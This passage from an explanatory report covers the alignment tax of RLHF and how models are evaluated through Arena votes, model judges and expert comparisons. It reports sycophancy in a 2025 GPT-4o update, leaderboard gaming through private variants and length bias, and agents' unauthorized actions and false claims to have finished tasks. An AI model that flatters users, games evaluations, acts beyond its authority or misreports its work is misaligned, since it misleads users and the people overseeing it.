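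An experiment in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which used a different training method, fits this explanation. Researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, and two internal steps of the method relied on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. That ability decayed during training, and the score eventually collapsed to zero in every run. The researchers then added KL penalties on the model's outputs for those two steps, and the collapse stopped. A KL penalty can evidently protect an ability when it applies to outputs that use that ability. Even with the penalties, however, longer training hardly improved the final results.

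Mixing in pretraining text may also slow forgetting without stopping it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, with three random seeds, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below them.

### What PPO-ptx did not repair

When the 175B model was tested without examples in the prompt, mixing recovered about 78% of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. With examples, mixing eliminated the SQuADv2 loss and recovered about three-quarters of the loss on both DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 by nearly three points with or without examples.

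The paper lists DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as the tasks on which PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3. At the largest size, it trailed on SQuADv2 only when the prompt had no examples. On DROP without examples, it scored little more than half as high as GPT-3. The abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" therefore understates the losses overall, though it is reasonable for most of the tasks when the prompt included examples.

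### Truthfulness

Pretraining text also contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. The table shows the percentage of answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions that automatic graders classed as both truthful and informative.

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175B | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

PPO greatly improved the scores at every model size, but mixing in pretraining text removed some of the gain. The smallest model lost nearly three-quarters of its gain. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing may make undesirable behavior more likely if the pretraining data contains it, and they suggest filtering the data first.

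The automatic graders exaggerated the improvement, as TruthfulQA's creators pointed out to OpenAI. In the human evaluation, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, whereas the automatic scores for the 175B models imply nearly three times as often. The same fault could explain some of the difference between PPO and PPO-ptx. But the human evaluation also suggests that mixing in pretraining gradients made small models perform worse, since only the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

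A model can score well on truthfulness alone by saying very little. In another version of the test, the prompt instructed models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With that prompt, the automatic graders classed 94.4% of the 175B PPO model's answers as true, but only 58.8% as both true and informative.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, ranging from harmless to highly toxic, and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. The table shows the average scores for the 175B models; lower scores are better.

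| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt gave no instruction. It was less toxic when the prompt asked for respectful output and much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive output. The change was mainly in how well the model followed the instruction. Labelers found the same pattern when they judged continuations of 1,729 prompts with no instruction or with the respectful one.

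Labelers also rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its outputs least and found them the least connected to the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote very short or broken continuations. A model that writes almost nothing can score low on toxicity and high on truthfulness.

For bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two versions and computed the entropy

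H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of the probability given to the first version. An even split gives 1 bit, the least biased result possible, and an 80–20 split gives 0.72 bits.

The largest InstructGPT model scored almost the same as GPT-3 on Winogender, which tests gender and occupation (0.737 against 0.735), and on CrowS-Pairs, which tests several kinds of stereotype (0.413 against 0.410). With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on both Winogender (0.696 against 0.796) and CrowS-Pairs (0.243 against 0.362).

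Entropy doesn't show which version a model favors, so a model that always chose the sentence contradicting a stereotype would score as badly as one that always chose the stereotype. The researchers thought the instructed models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypical. The results give no evidence that RLHF reduced bias, and only weak evidence that the respectful instruction made stereotyping worse.

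### Does the tax grow with the model?

In OpenAI's tests with worked examples in the prompt, the largest PPO model (175B) lost more points than the smaller models on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and HellaSwag. The 6B model lost the least on all four. Larger models started with higher scores, but the pattern is the same when the losses are calculated as percentages of GPT-3's score.

By contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF improved the benchmark scores of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt included no examples, and left the scores steady when it did. RLHF made their small models worse on many benchmarks.

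Size alone can't explain both sets of results, since OpenAI's 175B model was the largest and lost the most. The two companies used different pretrained models, human feedback and benchmarks, and any of these could matter. For instance, training on conversations might help a model understand questions that come without examples, but lower its scores on other tests by making its answers wordy.

Benchmark losses also depend on the alignment method. In an earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic tried to produce a helpful assistant by placing a long prompt before each request. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that Anthropic saw no significant alignment tax from prompting. A prompt can still make individual answers worse, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original model.

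### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. They first trained it to follow instructions, then used a simpler method than PPO for most of their RLHF experiments. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model to imitate the highest-reward answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

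The remedy that worked best was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

new weight = (1 − α) · weight before + α · weight after

If a weight was 0.10 before RLHF and 0.20 after it, setting α to 0.2 gives 0.12. The averaging happens after training, so a developer can try many values of α without retraining the model.

Stopping training early, penalizing changes in the weights and several other methods also reduced the alignment tax, but they lowered the reward more for the same benefit. In a separate test with PPO, averaging was much more effective than a stronger KL penalty. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the penalty is a poor way to prevent forgetting.

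Lin and colleagues also tried adding pretraining text, up to four times as much as the RLHF data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that the sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. It contained at most 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data, or about 0.13% (the paper gives smaller figures).

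This comparison doesn't show that averaging would have beaten PPO-ptx on InstructGPT. The replay test trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using PPO, and it controlled the strength of the pretraining signal only through the amount of text, without a separate weight like γ. Another difference is that Lin's team measured losses from the instruction-trained model, while OpenAI measured them from plain GPT-3, so only OpenAI's alignment tax includes any loss caused by supervised training.

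Averaging only the lowest third of the model's layers sometimes improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues argue that these layers represent basic features of language that every task needs, so combining two versions of them can improve performance across tasks. They therefore developed a method that uses a different α for each part of the network.

Averaging raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that other researchers had trained on preferences, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. On a second Zephyr model the win rate rose by only 0.2 points. The gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. All the preference judgments came from reward models and GPT-4, so the results don't show whether people would like the averaged models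 as much as the originals.

### Forgetting in newer training methods

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised training more directly, defining it as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training target. Supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across Llama and Qwen models. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just written, which are already fairly likely under its current weights. In supervised training, it often has to imitate another model's answers, which can require larger changes to those weights.

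*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. Supervised training taught the model the new task faster but did more damage to its existing circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task. The researchers also argue that the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs doesn't fully predict how much a model forgets.

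InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern. Its 175B SFT model beat the plain PPO model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, with or without examples in the prompt, even though PPO also trains a model on its own answers. The training goal may explain the difference. The newer studies trained models on tasks with correct answers, while InstructGPT's reward model rewarded whatever labelers liked, which may have moved outputs further from the short answers that benchmarks require. Learning from its own answers probably helps a model retain what it knows, but it isn't always enough.

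Conversely, training for benchmark scores can make a model worse at following instructions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained two instruction-following models on long solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the models' scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 78.1 |
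| Supervised | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Supervised with a KL penalty | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 31.9 |
| Proximal supervised | 73.0 | 69.8 |

Both models became much better at mathematics, and most of their other scores rose too. For Qwen, the average over seven benchmarks outside mathematics fell by only two points, even though instruction following dropped by nearly 20. The KL penalty barely helped, and later reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't restore instruction following.

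The proximal method uses a rule from PPO. Once a token's probability has risen more than 28% above a recent reference value, training stops pushing it higher until the reference is updated. This preserved most of the instruction following but lowered average mathematics scores by about one point. The benefit depended on using the rule from the start. When Zhu and colleagues began with a period of ordinary supervised training, the models scored slightly higher on mathematics but lost about as much on IFEval as they had without the rule.

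It is unclear how many developers still mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning. One obstacle is the cost. Another is that, as Lin and colleagues point out, the pretraining data for most models isn't public, so a team that starts from another company's model usually can't use PPO-ptx in its original form. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists several alternatives, including weight averaging and training on demonstrations and preferences at the same time, neither of which requires the original pretraining text.

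## Win rates in use: public votes, model judges and expert comparisons

OpenAI could evaluate InstructGPT with about 40 screened contractors because it was comparing only a handful of its own models. By April 2025, one public website had ranked 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, using votes from any visitor. Developers who needed faster results were using language models as judges. Later in 2025, OpenAI began paying experienced professionals to compare models' work with work by other professionals in their field.

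### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The website, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* (around June 2026) that it had collected more than 82 million votes in total.

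A visitor to Arena types a request and receives replies from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one reply or declares a tie, and only then sees the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if the voter didn't know which models wrote the replies. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports the scores on an Elo-like scale.

Arena filters and reweights the raw votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters, strengthened in July 2025, that limit how often the same popular prompt can count (which removes about 10% of votes) and discard conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name (under 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. It gives less weight to very common pairings so that a model's rating doesn't depend on how often the site showed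 it.

Arena also adjusts for presentation. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, introduced "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry equation:

log odds that A beats B = a − b + c₁ · (difference in length) + c₂ · (difference in headings) + c₃ · (difference in bold text) + c₄ · (difference in lists)

Here a and b are the two models' scores, and the c values measure how much voters reward each feature. This model adds three features to the length correction from the Reddit summarization study. With style control on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third.

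In May 2026, Arena added two more terms. It had started turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these chats favored the reply on the left and models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The first preference is plainly a bias, but the second is less clearly one, because a reply that continues in the same manner may suit the conversation better. Removing the second effect therefore involves a judgment about what the rating should measure.

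These corrections apply only to features that software can count. Visitors aren't asked to check facts, and a regression can't adjust for false statements they didn't notice.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

A high place on the leaderboard is valuable to developers, so they have a reason to optimize for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

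Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is partly due to chance. If every score has a standard error of s, the highest is on average about 1.5s too high with 10 variants, 2.0s with 27 and 2.2s with 50.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the higher score. The margins were about 21 points either way, which puts the standard error s at about 11. Choosing the best of 27 identical models would add roughly 21 points, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

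The gain shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena's own analysis puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure, about 14. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent results: about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and about 27 to produce the second. Arena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily, and the simulated gain depends heavily on it.

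A developer can select for real differences between versions of a model as well as for luck. In a second live test, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had done well on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, and nine models ranked between them. If the difference is real, collecting new votes won't remove it.

Arena regards this as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Whether it is one depends on how closely the preferences of Arena's voters match those of other users. In the best-known case for doubt, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human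 preference". Arena added the public version and changed its rules.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few private variants, for example three. Since September 2025, Arena has instead labeled a model tested under a code name "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force from April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw an unreleased one before its rating has settled. Votes cast after release correct for a lucky score in private testing, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried. Willison had complained that the operators' first response didn't address this, and that withholding scores hides useful information about how well a company is doing.

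The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favors large companies. Arena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle. It tested nine unreleased models in early 2025 for Cohere, which employs many of the critics. Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, and Arena earns part of its income by selling evaluations to model developers, so both have an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

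One of their disputes is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the site's data, and that models with public weights but restricted licences or undisclosed training data had received another 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that Arena gave for open models in its reply.

### Training on voters' questions

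Each comparison also gives developers a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. An OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

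To see whether the prompts help, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It had little effect on the model's performance on other tasks.

Arena objected that a language model, not a person, judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that a model's public rating would rise nearly as much. But the experiment shows that a developer can improve a model on the kind of request voters make without improving it much elsewhere. InstructGPT was also trained on the kind of request it was judged on, which gave it an advantage over models trained on public datasets and gave OpenAI's customers a reason to prefer it. The same advantage is misleading on a leaderboard that people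 read as a measure of general quality.

### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI soon restored an earlier version.

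OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to shape its models, and that it had given short-term feedback too much weight in this update. Before the launch, it had also run A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and automated tests of its behavior, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, generally looked good too.

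Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. But the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release it. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers.

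That is easier to see afterwards, because expert testers probably have vague misgivings about many harmless updates. OpenAI's account doesn't say how often it had ignored such comments without regretting it. The more useful lesson is that people who rate replies to their own messages are the ones being flattered, and they give their ratings before they know how following the advice will turn out. InstructGPT's labelers judged replies to other people's requests, so flattery in those replies was not aimed at them. A larger A/B test would only have measured users' immediate reaction more precisely.

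As a remedy, OpenAI planned mostly to gather other kinds of evidence. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists more evaluations for problems of this sort and more chances for users to test a model before release, along with changes to training.

### Replacing people with language models

A language model can compare two answers in seconds and costs far less than a human labeler. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much replacing people with model judges changes the results in *AlpacaFarm*, a system for developing RLHF methods with simulated feedback. The model judges cost about one-fiftieth as much as crowdworkers and agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single annotator. Rankings of training methods based on simulated and human feedback had a correlation of 0.98.

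To get realistic results, the researchers combined several different judges and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. A single GPT-4 judge had been too consistent to reproduce the decline in quality that OpenAI saw when it over-optimized its summarizers.

A correlation between rankings can hide large errors in the win rates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is a clear example. It introduced DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts, then checked its judgments against people's. Each row below compares one system with the same opponent, a PPO model that always chose its most probable next word. The two GPT-4 columns used the same instructions, except that the second also asked for a concise summary.

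| System | Human win rate | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised model | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 17% | 13% | 12% |

All three judges ranked the systems in the same order. For the DPO model, GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with individual people 70% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (65%). But it put DPO's win rate against PPO at 47%, while people put it at 58%. The researchers would therefore have concluded from GPT-4's judgments that DPO lost, when people thought it won. With 272 human judgments, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

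With the simple prompt, GPT-4's win rates were all lower than the human ones. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking for concision removed most of the error for DPO but much less for the supervised model, whose GPT-4 win rate was still 11 points too low. A single agreement rate is therefore not enough to validate a model judge. Researchers also need to compare its win rates with human ones for the systems they intend to rank.

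AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions, had the same weakness. It reports how often a model judge prefers a system's answers to those of a fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it was easy to exploit. A version of GPT-4 won 50% of comparisons against itself, as it should. Telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

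Their correction works like the one in the Reddit summarization study, with an added term for the difficulty of each instruction. It narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But matching Arena is a good sign only to the extent that Arena's voters are a good standard.

### Length, self-preference and shared errors in newer judges

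Newer judges still have these biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Trained annotators had compared each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They checked facts where necessary and spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair.

The model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the human annotators in 60.2%. When judging overall quality, both groups favored longer answers equally if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but if one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did. Long answers may also have differed in content, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gap to length.

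They measured self-preference by checking whether a judge chose answers from its own family of models more often than the annotators and unrelated judges did. Judges did so in nine of the 12 pairings tested, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5 showed the largest preference, for answers by a 2023 version of GPT-4. But being in the same family doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10 points but disfavored those of the same GPT-4 version by 7, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own.

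A bias of this size matters most in close contests. If a company uses its own model to compare a new release with a competitor's, and people would split 50–50, an 8-point self-preference would make the new release appear to win comfortably. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety, but annotators judged 94.6% of safety comparisons to be ties, so there were few preferences for the bias to affect.

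Some judges were also influenced by the order of the answers. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two answers. The best judges were much more consistent, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86.8%. Running every comparison in both orders is an easy way to detect this bias, and averaging the two results largely cancels it.

Adding more model judges is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the annotators, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. In 12.8% of comparisons on overall quality, all five gave the same verdict and the annotators disagreed with it. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Using judges from different companies would probably help little, since judges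 from the same family agreed with each other, on average, only about as much as unrelated judges did.

A good explanation does not show that a verdict is right, because judges can argue coherently for the wrong answer. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read judges' written reasons without seeing the answers being compared. When the verdict was wrong, readers could still tell 87% of the time which answer the judge had chosen.

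"Wrong" here means different from the choice of a single annotator, which a colleague or supervisor then reviewed. The study can't show how often a second annotator would have disagreed, and some of the judges' errors are probably differences of taste. This affects the 69% and 12.8% figures more than the comparisons of bias, which use averages over many pairs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained model judges to report disagreement by estimating what share of people would prefer each answer. One method used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and another used 50,000 prompts with one label each. For the same number of labels, the second usually worked better, which is in line with OpenAI's decision in 2020 to collect one label per comparison. A small model trained this way agreed with human annotators 73.2% of the time on a separate dataset. However, the training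 labels came from Gemini playing a series of randomly chosen characters, so the estimates largely reflect how one model simulates differences between people.

### Professionals comparing finished work

Public voters and language models may not be good judges of specialist work such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They came from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and included lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. Each wrote tasks based on real work and produced the finished result, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

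Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the professional's without knowing which was which. The Reddit summarization study also compared models with human work, but the human work here is much stronger because OpenAI paid these professionals to do their own jobs well.

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

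These figures count a tie as a win, so they aren't directly comparable with the win rates in earlier studies. If a tenth of Claude's comparisons had been ties, the usual half credit would have lowered its score from 47.6% to 42.6%. A model exactly as good as the professional would score above 50% on this scale if any comparisons were ties. If a fifth were ties, it would score 60%.

Expert judges noticed presentation too. Claude did particularly well on the appearance of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Layout is part of professional work that a client may reasonably care about. Unlike most crowdworkers, the experts also knew enough to find errors in the content, though it is harder to tell whether they always had the time.

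Experts evidently don't reach a consensus on which of two competent pieces of work is better. Two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's earlier labelers had. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the company offered it as a cheaper option for research, not as a replacement for expert grading.

GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do. Its tasks come with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. A large part of office work is finding out what the client wants, noticing that a file is missing, and revising a draft after someone objects. A model that matches professionals on 70% of GDPval's tasks therefore can't necessarily do 70% of their work.

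Arena also has an "Expert" leaderboard, but "expert" describes the prompts, not the voters. Since November 2025, Arena has ranked models separately on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialized reasoning. The person who wrote the prompt still casts the vote. That person may well be a specialist, but people often ask hard questions because they don't know the answer.

### Measuring what happens after the answer

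Preferences become harder to collect when a model works for an hour, running commands and editing files, because the user sees only part of what it did. In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard for such agents that combines preference votes with events from the session, such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or have to ask again.

Like the older automatic metrics, these signals don't require anyone to vote, but they have needed similar fixes. One signal, Bash Recovery, measured how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command. A model that never made a mistake received no credit, and the software sometimes counted an empty search result as a failure. On October 12, 2026, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command. Until September 30, a "steerability" score had a similar flaw, because it rewarded models for fixing mistakes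 after a user's correction but not for avoiding them.

In both cases, a model could get a worse score for doing better work, much as a good paraphrase could score zero on ROUGE. The new command score also uses a language model to decide what counts as a failure, so any bias in that judge now affects what looks like a simple count. On October 8, 2026, Arena added an index of failures that users are unlikely to notice or vote on, including unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.
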